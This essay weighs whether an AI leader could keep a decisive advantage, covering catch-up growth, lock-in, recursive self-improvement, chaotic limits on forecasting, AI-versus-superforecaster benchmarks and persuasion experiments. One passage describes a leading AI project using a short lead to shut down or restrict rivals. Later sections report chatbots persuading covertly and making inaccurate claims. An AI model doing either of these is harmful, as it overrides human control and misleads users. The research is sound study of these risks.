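Faster progress shortens the lead, measured in years, in the original model but lengthens it when copying is limited. The version with limited copying better fit data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that a country's people needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to catch up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below this threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because the threshold was estimated from the same data.

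By 1995 only four countries, including Mali, were below the threshold, which had risen slightly. According to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, Britain's income per head was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. So a lead can grow for two centuries even when much of the leader's knowledge is public.

### Increasing returns

Some leads last because being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. A technology has increasing returns when it becomes more useful or cheaper as more people adopt it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that chance events can then determine which of two technologies takes over a market, and that the winner may not be the better one.

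An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out the model. Here it is with invented numbers:

1. Two new engines, A and B, come onto the market. Half the buyers value A 10 points above B, and the other half value B 10 points above A.
2. Each sale makes an engine worth one point more to later buyers, because its makers learn from experience.
3. Buyers arrive in random order. At first they all follow their own taste, so the difference in sales goes up and down like a running count of coin tosses.
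4. Once one engine is 11 sales ahead, even the buyers who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it. From then on it makes every sale.

On average, the market reaches this point after 121 (11²) buyers. The engines are equally good and start with equal chances, but one ends up with the whole market. Arthur suggests that something similar may have happened with cars. Petrol engines gained a small lead over steam engines in the late 1890s, large manufacturers switched to petrol, and steam never got the same development.

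Returns can also diminish. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. If both technologies have diminishing returns, buyers move to whichever is behind, and the two share the market.

A ceiling can also prevent a takeover. If each engine stops improving after its first five sales, neither can make up the 10 points it needs to win over the other's customers. Increasing returns therefore produce a lasting lead only if they continue long enough to outweigh whatever else buyers care about.

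Increasing returns also don't guarantee that the early leader will win. W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute gives Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista as examples of increasing returns, but the losing companies were all popular before the ones that beat them. A large enough improvement or supply of new customers can overcome a head start.

### AI that improves AI

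In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. Yudkowsky compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction, whose outcome depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to.

Suppose each improvement to an AI system makes k further improvements possible. If k is 0.5, a first improvement leads to a total of two, counting itself, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If k is 0.9, the total is ten. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

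The speed depends on how long each round takes. The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Without the small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. An AI system that improves itself by rewriting its software might have short rounds, while one that must wait for new chip factories would have long ones. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, points out that training runs also take time and expensive hardware, however clever the researchers are.

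Self-improvement alone doesn't widen a lead. If two rivals both double in size every year, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. The ratio between them grows only if growth itself speeds up as they get larger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that AI could have this effect on whole economies, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. It uses the formula

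Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − aY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting size, t is time and a is a constant. A country twice as large then grows at twice the rate. Take two countries of sizes 2 and 1 that start by growing 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years their sizes are 10 and 1.7, and after 49 years they are 100 and 2. The formula gives the larger country an infinite size in year 50, so it can only describe a period before something slows growth down.

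The smaller country follows the same path as the larger one, always exactly 50 years later, but the difference in their sizes becomes enormous. Yudkowsky describes an extreme version in which a leading AI project is only seven days ahead of the next. If its system makes most of its progress in those seven days, it could shut down or restrict its rivals before they make the same progress.

### Could followers still copy?

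Forethought considers diffusion the most serious objection to its argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to foreign factories, which would then build many of the new machines. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it or its trading bloc produced more than half of world output and made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion.

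A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks less effort would be needed. Leaks, spying and ordinary copying happen at human speed, and they would not become 100 times faster just because the leader's progress did.

In the catch-up model, if g rises from 0.2 to 20 and c stays at 0.6, the follower drops from 75% of the leader's level to 3%, although it is only about nine weeks behind. If c also rises a hundredfold, the follower stays at 75%. Followers with good AI systems of their own might speed up their copying, so c is unlikely to stay fixed, but nobody knows whether it would keep pace with g.

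The large lead would also shrink if the burst of progress ended. With g back at 0.2 and c still 0.6, the follower would recover from 3% to 68% of the leader's level within three years. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, though a follower too far behind to copy well would take longer to recover.

Yudkowsky expects one project to pull ahead, mainly because it could gain a lot by improving its own AI. Secrecy would help it do so, as would AI designs so different that one project couldn't use another's improvements. He acknowledges evidence against this, such as chess programs progressing faster once open-source developers shared their methods. By Yudkowsky's account, the economist Robin Hanson instead expects most improvements to come from the world economy as a whole, with no single AI system contributing more than a tiny part.

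### Is designing machines like playing chess?

In his 2018 CITP post on chess ratings, the computer scientist Ed Felten questions whether self-improvement would speed up at all. If designing better machines is like chess, where exponential growth in computing power produced only steady gains in rating, each generation of AI will be only slightly better at designing the next. Felten assumes that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after a time T it is roughly proportional to T log T. Between year 10 and year 100, it would increase only 20-fold.

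Growth this slow would make leads less important even without a ceiling or any copying. A rival one year behind would have 86% of the leader's intelligence in year 10 and 99% in year 100.

But these percentages matter only if who wins depends on the ratio between two levels of intelligence. In chess, it depends on the difference in ratings, so a leader that stays 50 points ahead keeps the same advantage. Felten's argument could be right about self-improvement, then, without implying that rivals will become equal.

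The choice of scale also affects what counts as slow growth. On the Elo scale, a 400-point gain multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year raises this ratio against a fixed opponent by a third each year, which is exponential growth. Felten can rule out an intelligence explosion only by assuming that the ability to design machines grows like the rating rather than this ratio. Felten thinks diminishing returns in machine design are very plausible but says nobody can know for sure.

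Yudkowsky has to assume that AI systems get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. His evidence is that human evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the previous step did. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and evolution is a very different process from engineering. For one AI developer to keep its lead, the others must also be slow to copy its improvements. Evolution provides no evidence about that, since chimpanzees couldn't copy humans at all.

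### How long do companies stay ahead?

Companies have long copied each other, and few stay ahead for long. In *Sustained Competitive Advantage*, Wiggins and Ruefli (2002) studied more than 6,000 firms in 40 industries from the early 1970s to the late 1990s. Only about 5% of the firms outperformed others in their industry for at least ten years.

InformIT's *Persistent Winning and Losing* similarly reports that about 3% of the 1,000 largest US corporations consistently and significantly outperformed their industry's average from 1992 to 2002. If each year were a coin toss, fewer than one firm in a thousand would beat the average eleven years in a row, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the results of these 30 or so firms.

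These studies measure leads in results, and a firm can lose its extra profits while still ahead in ability, for example if competition forces it to cut prices. Also, none of the firms could improve itself as quickly as Yudkowsky imagines an AI system could. The figures are better evidence of how fast rivals copy than of what would happen if a leader's progress kept accelerating.

A later study by Wiggins and Ruefli, *Schumpeter's ghost*, found that competitive advantage had become significantly harder to sustain over time. Firms that stayed ahead increasingly did so through a series of short advantages instead of a single long one.

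Wibbens, in *Performance persistence in the presence of higher-order resources*, estimated that a competitive advantage lasts about 18 years on average. According to Workplace Insight (2019), the estimate comes from a mathematical model based on data from 4,000 US firms over three decades. The model includes what Wibbens calls higher-order resources, such as good strategic planning and skill at buying other companies. These don't raise profits directly, but they help a firm replace its patents, brands or factories as they lose value.

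The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Wiggins and Ruefli counted firms that stayed in a small top group, and a firm can drop out of that group while keeping some advantage. Both results also suggest that rivals can copy a particular product or method faster than they can copy the ability to keep finding new ones.

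## How far can skill improve the prediction of events?

A company that keeps inventing new products still has to guess which ones people will buy. The limit on how well anyone can predict events may be low, even where the range of possible actions is unlimited, because some events depend on details that nobody can measure. Rivals could then stop getting better at prediction while still inventing new things to do.

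### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast begins at e and multiplies by m at every step. It reaches E, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, after

n = ln(E/e) / ln(m)

steps. To see one step further ahead, the forecaster must measure the starting state m times as precisely.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works this out for an idealised table on which a ball bounces between three round posts, each with a radius of 2 cm and set 5 cm apart. Because the posts are curved, each bounce widens the gap between two slightly different paths at least fivefold. Once the error in the predicted path exceeds 2 cm, the ball may miss the next post.

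| Precision of the launch | Bounces before the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3 |
| A thousand times finer | 7 |
| A million times finer (the width of an atom) | 11 |

A player with a thousand times a rival's precision can predict only four more bounces. The last row is close to a physical limit because, under quantum mechanics, no one can measure the ball's position much more precisely without making its speed less certain. More intelligence wouldn't help, since the geometry is already simple.

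Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that similar limits apply to many other predictions, even for a mind with unlimited computing power. Their main example is the weather, where they write that detailed simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate when forecasting more than about ten days ahead. Some features of chaotic systems, such as averages, can still be predictable, and a superintelligence might find patterns in them that humans have missed. But in some systems the averages also change chaotically.

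Even for the weather, researchers disagree about how far ahead skilful prediction is possible. The traditional estimate is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful "hindcasts", or forecasts of past weather, at least 33 days ahead. The researchers used machine learning to adjust the estimated starting state of the atmosphere so that the forecast better matched the weather that followed, which a real forecaster wouldn't yet know. The result shows that suitable starting states exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could find them in time to make a forecast.

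Forecasts can also improve for decades while still short of such a limit. The winds that steer hurricanes are chaotic, yet the US National Hurricane Center's average error in predicting a storm's position three days ahead has fallen by more than half since 1990, and it was still falling in the 2020s. No one in 1990 could have worked out how much improvement was left just from knowing that a limit existed.

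Elections, wars and markets are harder to assess than the weather. They involve many people reacting to one another and look unpredictable, but AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) acknowledges that it is hard to prove such systems are chaotic. For example, nobody has an equation for the behavior of a coalition government from which to calculate m.

### Does long-range strategy reward intelligence?

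Barak and Edelman (2022) apply this reasoning to strategy in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They argue that intelligence helps most with problems of medium difficulty. Simple rules are enough for the easiest predictions, and even the best forecaster can't beat a rule of thumb on events far enough ahead. An AI system should therefore have a large advantage as an engineer, because others can test its designs before using them, and a much smaller one as a chief executive, because it may take ten years to learn whether a strategy works.

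Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. Both have excellent engineering, so the first can gain an advantage only through strategies too intricate for a human to follow. They expect the unpredictability of the world to make most of these strategies worthless. The same reasoning would apply to two AI systems of unequal ability. The better one might design much better products, but its ten-year plan would be little better than its rival's.

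Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists 1.0, but members of parliament scored only 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored 0.85, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

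This is weak support. AI Impacts notes that firms may trade some intelligence for other qualities, such as charisma, which would produce the same pattern even if intelligence were very useful to a leader. The scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 for executives with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for those with at least 250, so the executives with the most to plan also score highest. And the data come from a narrow range of human ability, so we can't tell from them what a mind far outside that range would gain.

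A reader of the essay objected to dividing work into short-term and long-term, because mathematicians may pursue a programme for decades before it produces a proof, while many companies plan for the next quarter. AI Impacts accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence but finds no argument that the benefit falls close to zero. It also doubts that humans with narrow AI tools could keep up with a superintelligence.

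### Steering without seeing far ahead

Good pinball players score well although they can't predict a dozen bounces ahead. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to the flipper, and avoid the part of the table where the motion is chaotic. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* concluded from this that chaos puts no useful limit on what a superintelligence can do. People cope with the weather partly by predicting it and partly by preparing for whatever comes. A farmer with irrigation and good drainage has less need to know whether the summer will be wet.

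A planner can also correct errors as they arise. Suppose a pinball player could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 millimetres after every bounce and nudge it back on course. The error would grow to 0.5 millimetres by the next bounce, when the player would remove most of it again. The player could keep the ball between the posts indefinitely with the same precision that allowed only three bounces without correction.

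If a player corrects the ball only at every second bounce, the error reaches 2.5 millimetres. If the player corrects it only at every fourth bounce, the error reaches about 6 centimetres and the ball is lost. So two rivals who predict equally badly can still get very different results if one can act more often.

Steering has limits too. Another commenter pointed out that a planner who can no longer observe and adjust a chaotic system soon loses control of it, and that opponents who react quickly can undo a clever intervention with much less intelligence than designing it required. A plan to win an election with a single well-placed rumour would have to work despite the reactions of thousands of people. The steering argument therefore rebuts the claim that chaos makes intelligence useless, but it supports plans that are constantly adjusted, not the long chains of cause and effect that Barak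 and Edelman had in mind.

### Measuring forecasters

The usual measure of a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

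q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Even a perfect forecaster cannot reduce the expected Brier score, which measures the squared error of a probability forecast, to zero when the outcome is uncertain. If an event has a true probability of 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21. A forecast that is ten percentage points off has an expected score of 0.22, so correcting it improves the score by only 0.01.

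But better information can lower the unavoidable part, though better reasoning can't. Suppose a new poll separates such events into two equal groups, with probabilities of 10% and 50%. The best possible score then falls to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reproduces the passage.

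### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported on an earlier round in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, and superforecasters were modestly ahead.

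In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system, which led the others, uses several models to search for news and combine their forecasts. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and often concern one-off events. The other half of the test uses questions generated from data series such as share prices, where AI systems can more easily look up past patterns.

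The human forecasts in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters, who made a single set in July 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems answering different questions two years later, and acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although experiments have shown that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but its point is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction specified teams.

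Another problem is that forecasters can copy the market. For each market question, participants saw the market price from ten days before their forecasts were due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged. On ForecastBench's scale, where 50 is equivalent to guessing 50% every time and 100 is perfect, copying would have scored 70.9 in August. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it exactly.

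Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they were given. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 entries would look good by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Both beat the price in uncorrected tests, which carry some weight because other people had singled out these two beforehand. But the superforecasters' result depends on only 57 market questions. Copying the price is also a hard baseline to beat, since the price already combines the judgement of many traders (see the section on financial trading).

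The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. The forecasting website Metaculus has run a more direct test, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions. The AI systems can't see the professionals' forecasts. The table, with figures from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score against the professionals, where zero means equal performance.

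| Season | AI team's score | Significant win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

In the summer season, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system, down from nine in the spring. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further than Wilson, writing that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But experts told Alexander that AI was still worse than superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the crime rate. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because the best evidence shows parity rather than a meaningful AI lead.

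### A limit, or a level that AI is passing?

A score near zero in 2026 could come from AI systems that had reached a natural limit or from systems that were on their way to surpassing human forecasters. The improvement between spring and summer was too small to be statistically significant, so it doesn't show whether progress has slowed. In the spring test, Metaculus gave the AI team's score a 95% confidence interval of −4.9 to 2.4. If scores varied similarly between questions, narrowing that interval to plus or minus one point would take about 1,300 questions instead of 99.

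The spring results do contain one piece of evidence against a limit. Only one probability gives the best expected score for any given information, so two teams that had both reached the limit with the same information would make the same forecasts and tie on every question. Instead, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, while many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins. The confidence interval implies that the two scores on a question typically differed by about 18 points. At least one team was therefore missing something the other knew or had worked out.

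*AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* offers a similar clue. According to the paper, the investment firm Bridgewater's AI forecaster did worse than the prices in heavily traded prediction markets, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the price alone, so the price must have left out some useful information. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) also doubts that AI forecasters are near their ceiling, because some of their faults, such as failing to read certain web pages, look easy to fix. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

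Forecasters can agree without being close to the best possible prediction. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. These estimates may be close to the best possible, or they may be similar only because all three forecasters relied on the same history of failed vaccines.

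Head-to-head scores could also mislead in the long run, because professionals increasingly use AI for their research. If both sides improve together, the score stays at zero even though neither has reached a limit. Organisers could detect this by entering an unchanged AI system every year and checking whether everyone else's lead over it keeps growing on questions of similar difficulty. They could also compare forecasts made at different times before the event. If next year's best forecasts six months ahead are as accurate as this year's at three months, forecasters are still learning to predict further ahead. If the best AI systems stop improving on both measures while their models get better at other tasks, a limit becomes much more likely. Astral Codex Ten expects a good indication by mid-2027 and a decisive answer a year later.

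Even if accuracy had a firm limit, rivals would still differ in how quickly and cheaply they could make forecasts. The forecast about colds took one of the AI systems five minutes and cost $8, while a team of human superforecasters might have needed weeks and tens of thousands of dollars. An organisation that can afford a new forecast every hour can adjust its plans far more often than one that buys a forecast every quarter, even if each forecast is no more accurate.

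## Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

The accuracy of forecasts is limited by what anyone can know about the future. Persuasion has a different limit, which is how far another person will change their mind. Most experiments ask participants how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after someone tries to persuade them. Others ask who they would vote for, or record choices that involve real money. Researchers usually report the effect in points, compared with a control group that nobody tried to persuade.

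### Limits that don't depend on the persuader

Any of these measures can level off while persuaders keep improving, and one reason is that the scale has a maximum. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. At least half had already put their chance of voting at 100%. Among Harris supporters who had put it lower, talking to the pro-Harris chatbot instead of the pro-Trump one raised it by 5.2 points. Among Harris supporters who had said 100%, the difference was 0.5 points.

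People with firm loyalties are also harder to persuade. The chatbots moved Americans' preferences between Harris and Trump by only 2 to 3 points. According to Smithsonian Magazine, similar chatbots shifted ratings of candidates by about ten points in Canada and Poland, and moved opinions on legalising psychedelics by 10 to 14 points in a smaller US experiment. The effect on the Harris–Trump race was probably smaller because most Americans had already made up their minds about the candidates, rather than because the chatbots argued much worse. Even so, the effect was large for a campaign. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

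### Larger models and longer conversations

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger language models write more persuasive messages. The study included 25,982 US adults and covered ten political issues. Participants outside the control group read one message of 150 to 250 words, written by one of 24 models or by human researchers. A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. The most advanced models tested, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although they were probably at least forty times larger. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers.

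Whether these results point to a ceiling depends on which curve is fitted to them. The researchers had planned to fit a logarithmic curve, on which every tenfold increase in model size adds the same number of points, with no limit. A curve that flattens out fit the data somewhat better. It predicts that a model ten times larger than the assumed size of the largest ones would gain less than one point, and a model a hundred times larger would gain 1.25. Small models often wrote incoherently or wandered off the topic, and larger ones did so less. The best models already had full marks for coherence and relevance, so extra size could not raise those scores, which may explain the flattening.

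The topic matters as well. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, showed that messages about veterans' healthcare changed opinions much more than messages about affirmative action did, and that model size made more of a difference on veterans' healthcare.

Persuaders who have reached the limit for single messages could still improve by switching to conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

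In these conversations, a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while giving it personal information about the participant added less than one point.

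Some of these gains are easy to copy. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer whose lead in persuasion comes only from a larger model could lose that lead quickly.

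Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at first. But about 30% of the claims in these most persuasive conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Still, a persuader who checks every claim will have fewer to use.

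### AI against human persuaders

Early comparisons between AI and human persuaders gave mixed results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. The results were also open to doubt because the humans may have had little reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid human persuaders for success. Participants earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz while a persuader tried to influence them by text chat. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, and argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

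Quiz takers chose the right answer 89% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% when a human did. The gap may be smaller for right answers because the human persuaders had only 15 points left to gain. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger opponents, and none of them matched it. They included 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The opponents also included professional canvassers and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

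| Persuader | Effect on opinions, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant. They couldn't match the speed of the AI, which wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and pace, it tied with the coached debaters.

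AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from volume, which is also limited. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, so three times as many claims brought 4.2 more points. Participants already had about 1,900 words to read, in roughly 6.5 replies of 294 words each. Three times as much text would take more than 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and few people would read that much about a policy they hardly care about.

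AI's lead also shrank with time. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, leaving AI ahead by only 1.5 points.

AI models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that they outperform standard campaign advertisements, some by more than others. These results are for each model alone, so they don't show which would win if two of them tried to persuade the same person.

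### Opinions, actions and attention

People can act without changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, on whether AI could get UK adults to sign real petitions. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Of eight strategies, giving facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised them by 23.7 points. Persuaders who are equally good at changing opinions could therefore differ widely in how often they get people to act, and vice versa.

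All of these experiments paid people to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The study had 3,160 people spend four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the experiment. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots argued against their views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

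The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The subject never came up for four in ten participants in the covert group, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Opinions also moved little among those who did encounter it, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a whole conversation. Even if a better model doubled the covert effect, it would be only about a fifth of the open one.

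### When both sides argue

In most of these experiments, each participant heard from only one persuader. Lin and colleagues came closer to a contest by testing a chatbot for each candidate, but no participant talked to both. The pro-Harris chatbot added 2.1 percentage points to the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot added 1.4 to Trump's share. If both campaigns had reached equal numbers of voters, most of these gains would have cancelled out, and the remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance.

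Equally persuasive campaigns cancel out only if they reach the same number of people. Suppose two campaigns each move the voters they talk to by 3 points, in opposite directions. If one reaches 40% of voters and the other 10%, average opinion moves 0.9 points towards the first. If both reach 40% but one moves its voters by 3.3 points instead of 3, average opinion moves only 0.12 points towards it. An advantage in reach is also likely to be more common, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to messages usually varies far more than their persuasiveness.

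*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments in which chatbots and traditional methods were equally persuasive. The estimated cost of persuading a voter was $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. Traditional methods were still easier to expand, so chatbots would not necessarily reach more voters despite costing less.

Timing could also decide a contest between equals. In the UK conversation experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Suppose two persuaders each move a voter by 10 points in opposite directions, and the effects add up. If one speaks a month before the election and the other on the last day, the voter ends up 6 points closer to the later speaker's side.

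The first speaker can respond by warning the voter. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to an AI system that tried to change their political views. Some first read a short notice saying that such systems can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The notice reduced the change in their views by 48%. Telling participants which side the AI would take, in addition to the notice, made no significant difference.

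In the example, such a warning would reduce the later speaker's effect from 10 points to about 5. The later speaker would still finish about a point ahead if the first had spoken a month earlier, but almost 5 points behind if the first had spoken the day before. In practice, a warning from a rival might work less well, because Orchinik and Rand's participants read a neutral warning immediately before the conversation. Awareness doesn't remove the effect altogether, either, since the AI in the election experiments still had an effect on participants who knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

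Two campaigns can also change many minds while leaving the average opinion unchanged. If each wins over some of its opponents, views move closer together. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) found that chatbots reduced polarisation over immigration and the war in Ukraine. In the first of two experiments, the reduction was 20 percentage points and lasted a month.

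The company that supplies the AI may be the best-placed competitor. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides use the same systems, their developer could tip the contest by deciding which positions the systems will argue for. Doing this secretly can put users off. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, participants in the covert group were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. But the developer may need only a small effect, because a close election has a winner even when the two campaigns are almost equally persuasive.

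### Can AI persuade people against their own interests?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, arguing that humans are already close to the ceiling. But in the contest to change political opinions through text chat, AI's effect was about 50% larger than that of world-class debaters, which suggests that even they were well short of the ceiling in that setting.

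Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act against their interests, however. The same researchers also had AI and professional canvassers ask participants to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. The donors had less money afterward, but many were probably glad to have helped. About four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision.

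Liu and colleagues' quiz comes closer on this point, because choosing a wrong answer cost participants money. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants hoping for a bonus, so the result doesn't show that AI would outdo trained persuaders. Quiz takers who were misled also believed they were choosing the right answer, so the result doesn't show that AI can persuade people to do something they know will hurt them.

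These experiments therefore don't refute the prediction, though they leave it with less support than before. AI has beaten trained persuaders, and it has beaten untrained ones at getting people to make costly mistakes. It would be surprising if it never had an advantage over trained persuaders at getting people to make such mistakes. Large losses might be different, since people may guard their savings from any persuader more carefully than a small bonus.

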